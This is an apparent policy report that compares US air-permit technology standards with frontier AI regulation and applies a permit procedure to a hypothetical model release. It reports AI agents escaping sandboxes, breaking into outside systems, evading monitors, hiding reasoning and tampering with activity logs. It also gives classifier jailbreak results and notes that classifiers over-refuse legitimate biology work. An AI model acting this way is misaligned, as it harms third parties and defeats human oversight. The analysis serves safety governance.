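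A rule of this kind would give AI developers the strongest reason to invent safeguards, because they couldn't get a licence without them. But somebody has to say which precautions are scientifically necessary. Reactor engineers disagreed about a great deal, but they could calculate how a core might overheat and what would contain it. AI researchers have no equivalent theory of how a model comes to pursue the wrong goals. A regulator applying the Kalkar rule today might therefore have to refuse every licence or fall back on asking what the best developers do.

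### The circle of use and requirement

Most of the tests less strict than the German nuclear standard depend on whether somebody has used the method. Authorities therefore hesitate to require a method until plants have used it, while companies have little reason to pay for it until an authority requires it.

Carbon dioxide permits seem to show this happening. Haber and Kakade (2021), in *Revitalizing Greenhouse Gas Permitting Inside a Biden EPA*, searched the EPA's database of past permits for carbon dioxide decisions from 2010 to 2020. They found 71 plants with 241 units, such as boilers and turbines. The entries for 63 units listed "no feasible controls". Most of the others had only a general phrase such as "good combustion practices", and only about 20 named a specific measure. Each entry that names no specific measure makes it a little easier for the next applicant who searches the database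 to report that no controls exist.

Haber and Kakade also describe a permit Kentucky issued for a steel mill in 2020. About eight years earlier, the EPA had published a paper on available and emerging ways to cut greenhouse gases from steelmaking. Kentucky did not consider many of the methods listed as available in the paper, and did not check whether the emerging ones had since become available.

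This evidence is only suggestive. Capturing carbon dioxide is expensive, so permit writers might have rejected better controls over cost even if they had looked harder. The database is incomplete because states submit entries voluntarily. The two authors are also former EPA employees who want stronger permits. The Kentucky case is stronger evidence, because a state cannot reject a method for its cost without considering it.

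A new method can build a track record before regulators require it. The EPA noted in its 1996 proposal that companies often install advanced controls voluntarily, to keep their emissions below the threshold for a full review. Once such a control has run for long enough, regulators can require it of other companies. A method can also build its record abroad or in another industry, and some laws offer waivers for unproven methods. But all of these routes depend on somebody having a reason to use the method first.

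### When the list closes

A method that works can still arrive too late for a particular permit. Under the top-down procedure, the list of techniques stays open until the final permit is issued. In a 1987 Honolulu case, the Administrator considered even later evidence and sent back a permit that Hawaii had issued for a waste incinerator without scrubbers. The new evidence included presentations at three conferences, two of them held after the state had issued the permit.

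Companies complained that they might have to redesign a plant long after applying. In response, the EPA proposed in 1996 to set an earlier cutoff for the methods an applicant must consider. If no rule or permit required a new method, an applicant would have to consider it only if its six-month trial had ended at least 90 days before the application was complete. The agency wanted to allow time for news of the method to spread through trade journals.

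Suppose a company completed its application on 1 June. The method must have started running by early September of the previous year, and the trial must have ended by about 3 March. The shortest time from first operation to compulsory consideration would therefore be about nine months.

Members of the public could still propose a newer method, but the authority could require them to supply evidence, such as where the equipment was running, who made it and how it had performed. The EPA recognised that private citizens might struggle to get this data, and suggested that they submit logs of the telephone calls they had made to company officials. The authority could reject the method if it found the evidence inadequate. It would normally stop considering newer methods when the comment period closed. The EPA also asked whether states should be able to ignore anything that emerged after an application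 was complete.

The EPA adopted other parts of the proposal in 2002 but not these. The companies' concern was reasonable, because a large project is hard to plan if the requirements may change until the last day. An AI permit could reduce the conflict by setting different cut-off dates for different safeguards. An early cut-off makes sense for a technique that a developer has to build into months of training, but much less sense for a monitor that the developer can add to a finished model in a few days.

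### Carbon capture and the power-plant rule

In May 2024, the EPA issued carbon dioxide standards for power plants under the "adequately demonstrated" provision. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *EPA Kills 90% Carbon Capture Rule; Green Light for M-U Gas Power* (2026), the central requirement was that new base-load gas plants and long-lived coal plants capture 90% of their carbon dioxide by 2032.

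The EPA's main example was a coal unit at Boundary Dam in Canada, which has captured carbon dioxide since 2014. Its designers aimed for a 90% capture rate, but technical problems had kept the average well below that. The agency argued that engineers now knew how to avoid those problems. For gas plants, it relied partly on a plant in Massachusetts that had captured carbon dioxide from a fraction of its exhaust. Opponents replied that no gas-fired power plant had captured carbon dioxide at full scale. *Sierra Club v. Costle* allows the EPA to make this kind of projection, but this was a large one.

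A new administration reached the opposite conclusion. On 14 September 2026, the agency repealed most of the rule, including the capture standards for existing coal plants and new base-load gas plants. In a fact sheet, the EPA (2026) said the technology was "not available at the scale and pace required" to produce the promised benefits, and estimated the savings at up to $310 billion. *Rescission Of Carbon Emissions Standards For Power Plants* (Menton, 2026), a blog post that supports the repeal, quotes the agency's finding, in the statute's language, that 90% capture "has not been adequately demonstrated", that its costs are unreasonable, and that plants cannot achieve the limit.

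A method can be available at one plant without being available at a larger scale and a fast pace. Engineering determines whether a capture unit works at a single plant, but installing one at hundreds of plants by 2032 also depends on suppliers, pipelines and places to store the gas. In 2011, the EPA had told permit writers to include carbon capture in the first step of the BACT procedure for large emitters, though it expected many plants to rule it out later.

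Lutz and Lawrence (2026) report in *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* that the trade group for investor-owned utilities supported the repeal of the standards based on carbon capture. While the repeal was still a proposal, Harvard's environmental and energy law programme objected that the EPA was relying on policy justifications instead of the criteria in the statute (EELP, 2025).

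Health and environmental groups have sued (Gopal, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*, 2026), filing their petition in the D.C. Circuit on 17 September, the day the repeal appeared in the Federal Register. The case will probably require the government to criticise carbon capture, a technology it has at other times promoted and subsidised (SEJ, *Trump’s Power Plant Air Rule Revives Old Carbon Capture Dispute*, 2026). A pre-2024 standard that requires partial capture at new coal plants survives for now, but the EPA has proposed to repeal it along with every other greenhouse gas standard for power plants.

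The two decisions came 28 months apart, and the statute did not change in between. A company that began developing better capture equipment in 2024, expecting power plants to need it by 2032, has now lost the legal requirement that would have created most of its customers.

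## What AI laws and bills already require

No AI law in force works like an air pollution permit. The European Union comes closest, because it expects developers of the most capable models to match the "state of the art" in parts of their safety work. Three American states make developers publish their safety practices but set no minimum standard for them. Several federal proposals would go further, but Congress has passed none of them.

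| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it demands | Who judges adequacy | Does the level rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | State-of-the-art evaluations and "appropriate" safeguards | The developer, then the Commission's AI Office | In principle, as the state of the art advances |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure | The developer | Only if developers raise it themselves |
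| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure | The developer | Only if developers raise it themselves |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The developer, with auditors checking | Only if developers raise it themselves |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill | No binding safety standards | A new regulator could block dangerous models | There is no federal minimum to raise |
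| MONITOR Act (federal) | Bill | Approval before release | A new regulator | Depends on the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability | A new regulator | Depends on the regulator |
| ARI blueprint (federal) | Advocacy group's proposal | Minimum standards for every safety framework | The regulator | Yes, on a fixed cycle |

### Europe's "state of the art"

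The AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. An EU-wide code of practice spells out these duties. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". It also requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but does not explicitly hold this work to the same standard. The Act is therefore much vaguer about how well companies must reduce risks than about how well they must test their models.

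The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives the details. A company can sign the Code or show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework. Before putting each model on the market, they assess its risks and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They may go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, using criteria that they define and justify themselves. The main difference from a permit is that the company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release.

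The Code largely keeps the Act's distinction between measuring risk and reducing it. Evaluations and estimates of risk must be "at least state-of-the-art". Safety mitigations, such as filtering the training data or training a model to refuse certain requests, must be "appropriate". Under the Code's glossary, a company can meet that standard with best practices, the state of the art, or something newer.

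One of the Code's recitals (introductory statements that guide how to read the rest) narrows the gap. It recognises that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless the company can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk with a less advanced method. This resembles the American top-down procedure, except that a company can justify a weaker method only by showing that the danger is absent, not by citing the cost of a better one. This would be a very strict rule if it were binding, but because it is a recital and includes the word "often", it probably only strengthens the case for better methods.

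### Two meanings of the same phrase

The Commission has defined "state of the art" differently elsewhere. In June 2025 it asked two European standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec, to write standards for the part of the Act that covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated findings, that is "accepted as good practice in technology". This does not necessarily include the latest research that is still experimental or immature.

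The Code's glossary defines the same phrase as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what the companies themselves accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks.

Under the Code, the university group's method for detecting deception in small models might count as state of the art before any company had adopted it. The Commission's definition would require the method to be accepted as good practice first, which normally means that somebody has to be using it already. The Code's definition is therefore better for research, at least in theory.

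The two definitions apply to different parts of the Act, so they don't formally conflict, but they could later. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, developers of general-purpose models can also show compliance by following official European standards. If the Commission requests such standards and reuses its definition, companies could follow accepted practice instead of the research frontier. Standards also take a long time to write. The 2025 decision replaced a 2023 request, partly because CEN and Cenelec had reported significant delays.

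Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to determine what is state of the art or how to settle competing claims. They argue that the wider community of experts should decide, not the companies alone. They propose three criteria: a measure should be technically feasible, its burden should be proportionate to its effectiveness, and outsiders should be able to verify the claims made for it.

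Under their proposal, anyone could send the AI Office evidence of a better method. The Office would assess it with help from the Act's panel of independent scientists and announce any change. The Future Society (2026), a think tank that co-wrote the proposal, also wants the Office to keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. Unlike the EPA's database of past permits, a register built on research evidence could include a method that no company had yet used, which would help the Office require methods before companies adopt them.

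### How the Code could raise the level

The Code's requirements can tighten over time, because a signatory must keep its framework at least state of the art. Once a model is on the market, the company itself must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The Code's examples of such reasons are changes in how the company develops models, serious incidents, and changes in a model's risks. They don't include someone else inventing a better safety method, although the general duty to stay at the state of the art seems to cover that.

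In another recital, Samwald and colleagues wrote that the chapter should encourage companies to advance the state of the art. They mention methods that reduce a danger without removing useful abilities, such as blocking help with biological weapons but not with biomedical research. They acknowledge that this precision takes more technical effort. If a company can show that an alternative is at least as safe and more efficient, it should count as an advance "meriting consideration for wider adoption". This encourages new methods more than anything in the state laws does, but it doesn't require anyone to adopt them. The Code's security rules make a firmer allowance for alternatives, letting a signatory replace the listed protections against theft of its models with others that achieve the same objectives.

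At first, the Code probably wrote down existing practices more than it changed them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared an earlier draft with companies' published documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures it checked. The report was not meant to assess compliance, and a passage in a policy document does not prove that the company follows it. But the findings suggest that the leading companies already claimed to do much of what the drafters asked for. If so, the Code's main early effect would be to spread those practices to companies that lagged behind.

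### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

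The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's new team had 38 members (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*), or roughly one per company. A study by the nonprofit Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030.

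In October, the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents.

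By late November, the Commission was asking both companies how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The answers could provide some of the first direct evidence of what companies do differently under the Act. But they will be hard to interpret, because a company whose agent has just broken into someone else's computers has reasons besides the Act to tighten its safeguards.

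The same newsletter describes an open letter that three advocacy groups, including Pour Demain and The Future Society, sent to EU leaders. The groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check them. They also urge the Commission to follow up its questions by using the rest of its powers, from testing models to removing them from the market.

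### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

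An audit can show that a developer keeps its promises even if those promises are inadequate. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises the state laws for making developers publish frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks meet any standard of adequacy.

California lawmakers deliberately chose not to set a standard in SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that acting too early might have entrenched ineffective policies, while waiting might have left the public exposed to serious risks. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. It is meant to produce the evidence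 that a later, stricter law would need.

Singer and colleagues found that risks once considered hypothetical had become documented concerns in the year after SB 53 passed. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. California still had to decide basic questions about applying the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Singer and colleagues also want the state to improve its ability to evaluate models and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their study does not show that SB 53 has improved any developer's safeguards.

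Disclosure could still help spread good methods, because a developer can read what its rivals do and copy it. Together, the published frameworks are a rough version of the list that begins the top-down procedure. A future regulator could ask a developer why it hasn't copied a rival's method, but a disclosure law doesn't require the developer to answer.

### Proposals in Congress and holds on releases

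By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI (*The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer, December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator stop a model but would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to a permit, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Its effect on research would depend on what the regulator required for approval. If a model only had to be safe enough, a developer that passed would have no further reason to adopt a better technique. If the regulator also required the developer to use the best technique available, the approval would work much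 like BACT.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. The evaluators might be its most useful feature for a technique standard, since they could see which methods work at several companies, including unpublished methods.

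In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill, which would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that it proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Any of these bills that has not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Their win may help the sponsors when they reintroduce their bills, but a president can still veto whatever passes.

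The federal government had already been stopping some models without any such law. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". These holds let the government refuse a release, as a permitting authority could, but without a published standard. A developer that doesn't know why the government stopped its model can't tell which safeguard would get it released, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with officials but little reason to invest in any particular safety method.

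### ARI's proposal for a rising minimum

ARI wants Congress to replace these ad hoc interventions with minimum federal standards that rise over time. Its blueprint is the closest to a ratchet of the AI proposals discussed here. It would apply to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have started or completed a training run of at least 10²⁶ computing operations. ARI recognises that computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and would have the regulator adjust the threshold.

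Each developer would publish a framework covering five areas of risk: chemical, biological and similar weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and autonomy, which includes misalignment and loss of control. For each area, it would explain how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, and which results would trigger a response. This resembles the state laws, except that the regulator would also decide whether the framework was good enough.

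The blueprint's complaint that adequacy standards are missing is fair to the state laws, but not to all AI law. The European Code commits its signatories to appropriate safeguards and state-of-the-art evaluations, and the AI Office can investigate whether a company has met its duties under the Act. But Europe lacks an agreed way to decide what the state of the art is. ARI would give that decision to the regulator.

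Under the blueprint, the regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on companies' commitments and research, the government's own technical analysis, independent studies, and examiners' findings from inspecting developers. It would use its own judgement rather than simply adopt average or even best industry practice. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require more of everyone in the next cycle, as happens under LAER when one plant achieves a lower emission rate. The regulator could apparently also demand more than anyone had achieved, because proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it". The blueprint doesn't specify how much more, or what evidence the regulator would need. American courts have had to settle both questions for the "adequately demonstrated" standard.

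ARI's rule against backsliding would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if safety research made it unnecessary, as long as the public's margin of safety never fell below the level of the previous cycle. This is sensible, because otherwise developers would have to keep outdated safeguards alongside better ones. But to apply the rule, the regulator would have to compare the margin of safety under two different sets of safeguards, which is hard without an agreed unit of misalignment.

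When a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. This default is stricter than BACT's, under which an applicant gets its permit once it accepts the strictest control. The government could also issue an emergency order against an imminent danger that the standards did not cover. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm.

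Several of ARI's safeguards are meant to prevent regulatory capture. Developers could contribute to the standards but not write them. Congress would fix the five areas of risk in statute, so the regulator could not remove any. Government examiners would do all the inspections at first. Private verifiers might later take over checking whether developers follow their own frameworks, but the government would always judge whether the frameworks were adequate. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers and government teams would rotate, and staff would face limits on moving between examiners and the companies they examine. In the final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between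 their findings would trigger a review.

These protections are stronger for inspections than for the standards. ARI accepts that developers have the deepest technical expertise, so the regulator would still depend heavily on them for information about what is feasible. Inspections inside the companies should reduce that dependence, provided the government can hire people who understand what they see.

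The blueprint also leaves the length of the cycle open, which could matter as much as any of its other details. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so a two-year cycle would allow about four revisions. ARI worries that automated research could advance faster than the standards are revised, and would require developers to report how much of their AI research they have automated, both quarterly and within four business days of any major change. The regulator would learn from those reports that its standards were falling behind, but it could not require a better safety method until the next revision, whereas under BACT a regulator can require one of the next applicant.

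## Running the procedure on a frontier model

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer applies for a permit to release a new model to the public. The model is about as capable as Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released a month earlier. Customers will ask it questions and use it as an agent that writes and runs code on its own. The applicant and the authority are fictional, but the measurements they argue over are real.

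The authority is worried about two hazards. A user might get the model to help make a biological weapon, or the model, acting as an agent, might do something harmful that nobody asked for, such as breaking into another company's computers. The five steps that American permit writers use for air pollution work tolerably well for the first hazard and badly for the second, mainly because testers can measure the first better.

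### The list of candidates

The applicant's list begins with classifiers, which are small models or detectors that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic uses them on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. The strictest control on the list would therefore be to offer the new model only to vetted organisations. The EPA doesn't usually make applicants build a different kind of plant, and an authority that followed its example would probably not require this restriction.

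Every frontier developer does some safety training, which changes the model itself so that it refuses harmful requests and keeps to its instructions. Its effect is easiest to see when the other safeguards are off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, told a pre-release Mythos 5.2 to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The model refused in 64% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of AISI's results. Safety training may also make a model refuse legitimate work, and developers balance the two effects differently with each release. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

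Monitoring typically uses one frontier model to review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitors for the company's own use of its models. Some of these monitors review activity afterwards, while others can block it. How well such monitors work is uncertain. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

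In an alignment audit, the developer puts the model through many simulated situations and has another model score its conduct. In an interpretability-based audit, the developer examines the model's internal activity as well as what it writes. Anthropic does both, and when Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, Anthropic found signs in its internal activity that the model represented those actions as transgressive.

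Outside evaluation means giving the model to people who don't work for the developer. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents like this.

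Outside evaluators often work on the developer's terms. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. METR recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, though nothing suggests that its work delayed the launch. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review of its reasoning about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions, but the reviewers could rely only on the company's own report.

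Audits and outside evaluations, which make up half of this list, measure risk but don't control it by themselves. There are also few figures, and classifiers seem to be the only technique here for which a developer has published measurements of both the effect and the drawbacks.

In the second step, this applicant can rule out few techniques as technically infeasible, because every technique on the list is in use somewhere. A developer that planned to let users download its model would have a better argument for infeasibility, because users could delete the classifiers. But if the authority accepted that argument, it would set a weaker requirement for the models that are hardest to recall. It would do better to treat downloads as something the permit can restrict, just as an air permit can cap a turbine's operating hours.

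### Ranking safeguards against biological weapons

For biological weapons, the authority can count how often attackers get past the safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does it. Testers looked for a single strategy that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk breach if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards.

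They compared four designs. The table gives each design's running cost relative to the first. The last two costs are calculated from the savings that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| Design | Breaches found | Breaches per thousand queries | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.0089 | 150 |
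| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.0088 | About 28 |
| Two stages, using detectors that read the model's internal activity | No attack drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions in over 1,700 hours | Lowest of the four | Under 4 |

This resembles the ranking in an air permit, except that the best control is also the cheapest. In the gas turbine example, the last tons of pollution were by far the most expensive to remove. Here the applicant can't argue that the top option costs too much, so it accepts the fourth design and the authority hardly needs the fourth step. Before the cheaper designs existed, the decision would have been harder, because the authority would have had to judge whether roughly halving the breach rate was worth a 50% increase in running costs.

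That increase would have been substantial. The original classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). If the same figure applies to the first row of the table, the second design would have added about 36%, and the fourth adds less than 1%.

Wrongful refusals fell too. The original classifiers blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. When Anthropic ran the newest system silently on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The authority needs the refusal rate as well as the breach rate, because a developer can lower any classifier's breach rate by having it block more. The researchers therefore set each of the first two designs to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations before comparing them.

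An average over all users can still hide a heavy burden on a few of them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead. Biologists may find this a serious nuisance even though most customers never notice it. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. The authority would want to know what share of legitimate biology requests Fable still blocks. It could weigh those refusals as a side effect in the fourth step, like the ammonia that escapes from a catalytic control.

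### How far to trust the count

The breach rates are less precise than they look because they are based on few breaches. The first design had thirteen, and the second had two in about a third as many queries. If the two designs were equally easy to breach, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the second about a quarter of the time. An AI authority would have to allow for such errors in estimates of effectiveness, as air permit writers do in estimates of cost.

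The ranking also depends on what the authority measures. The second and third designs are practically tied on breaches per query, but the second looks better on time. Testers took an average of 33 hours to find a high-risk breach of the third design, and longer for the second. Queries may matter more if the attacker is a machine that can send thousands of them, and time may matter more if the attacker is a person who may lose patience.

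The results also depend on the testers' skill. Experts outside Anthropic's reward programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found strategies that worked against the third design on most of the forbidden questions. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and the questions since testing the first two designs. A permit that sets a limit would therefore also have to specify who attacks, for how long, with what tools and for what reward. Government testers could supply a common standard. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement. The testers could still bypass every system they tested.

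Even a perfect test would measure only the safeguard. Assessing how dangerous the model would be without it requires much more judgement. Under Anthropic's two thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company put Mythos 5.1 above the first threshold and below the second, and admitted some uncertainty.

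Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold but complains that Anthropic never says what result would have met it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures are informative, but it isn't obvious how many days or points would make a model too dangerous.

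The authority can at least require the best classifier without settling that question, especially when it adds so little to the running cost.

### Ranking controls on a misaligned agent

The authority next needs a unit for ranking the controls on the agent. The most obvious candidate is how often the agent breaks its limits in a test. Two tests of Mythos 5.2 show how much that rate depends on what the test measures.

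Mythos 5.2 looks like a great improvement in one sandbox test and a serious deterioration in another. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, according to 凤凰网科技, while no earlier model had exceeded 15%.

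Both results can be right, because a model could become better behaved and harder to catch at the same time. Anthropic's test seems mainly to measure how inclined a model is to overstep, while AISI's measures how well it can do so unnoticed when told to. An authority that ranked controls by Anthropic's test might conclude that safety training had nearly solved the problem, while one that used AISI's might conclude that monitoring was failing.

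The choice of denominator also matters, because AISI's 45% leaves out the runs in which the model refused. If Mythos 5.2 refused 64% of the time in the weakest sandbox too, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Which figure is better depends on whether the authority expects the model to keep refusing in real use. Counting only attempts is more cautious, since people who wanted to misuse an agent would look for ways to stop it refusing.

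Ranking the techniques is harder still. A permit writer can compare two scrubbers by looking at plants that use each one, and a developer can test a classifier's effect by turning it off and repeating the test. Safety training is part of the model, so measuring a particular method's contribution properly would mean training the model twice, with and without that method, and running the same tests on both versions. At the frontier this would be extremely expensive. Developers mostly test the finished model, with all its training included. When Mythos 5.2 scores 3.1% and Mythos 5 scores 39%, an outsider can't tell which of the many differences between them caused the gap.

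This may explain why Anthropic argues about misalignment in words. Its *Risk Report* breaks the argument into eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Together the claims form a kind of safety case for the overall judgement that the risk is low. Reviewers can look for weak points in such an argument, but a permit writer cannot rank "very unlikely" at one developer against "somewhat unlikely" at another.

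### A control that weakens as models improve

Some AI controls might stop working because the model has become more capable, a problem scrubbers don't usually have when a plant does. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used interviews with 25 experts to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor (*Loss of Oversight*). AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

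A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is useful only if the agent writes its reasoning down. AISI tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

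The developers have seen similar changes. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as less monitorable than earlier versions, and that OpenAI found a marked decline in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with records of their own activity. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

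AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Its monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. But the EPA presumes that a control works if another permit has already required it, and applying that presumption to monitors would be risky. A monitor's success on last year's model is only weak evidence that it will work on this year's, so the authority would have to retest the monitor on each new model.

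### Models that suspect a test

In an alignment test, the authority observes how a model behaves in an artificial situation and infers how it will behave in real ones. That inference becomes doubtful if the model can distinguish the two, whereas a gas meter gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is present.

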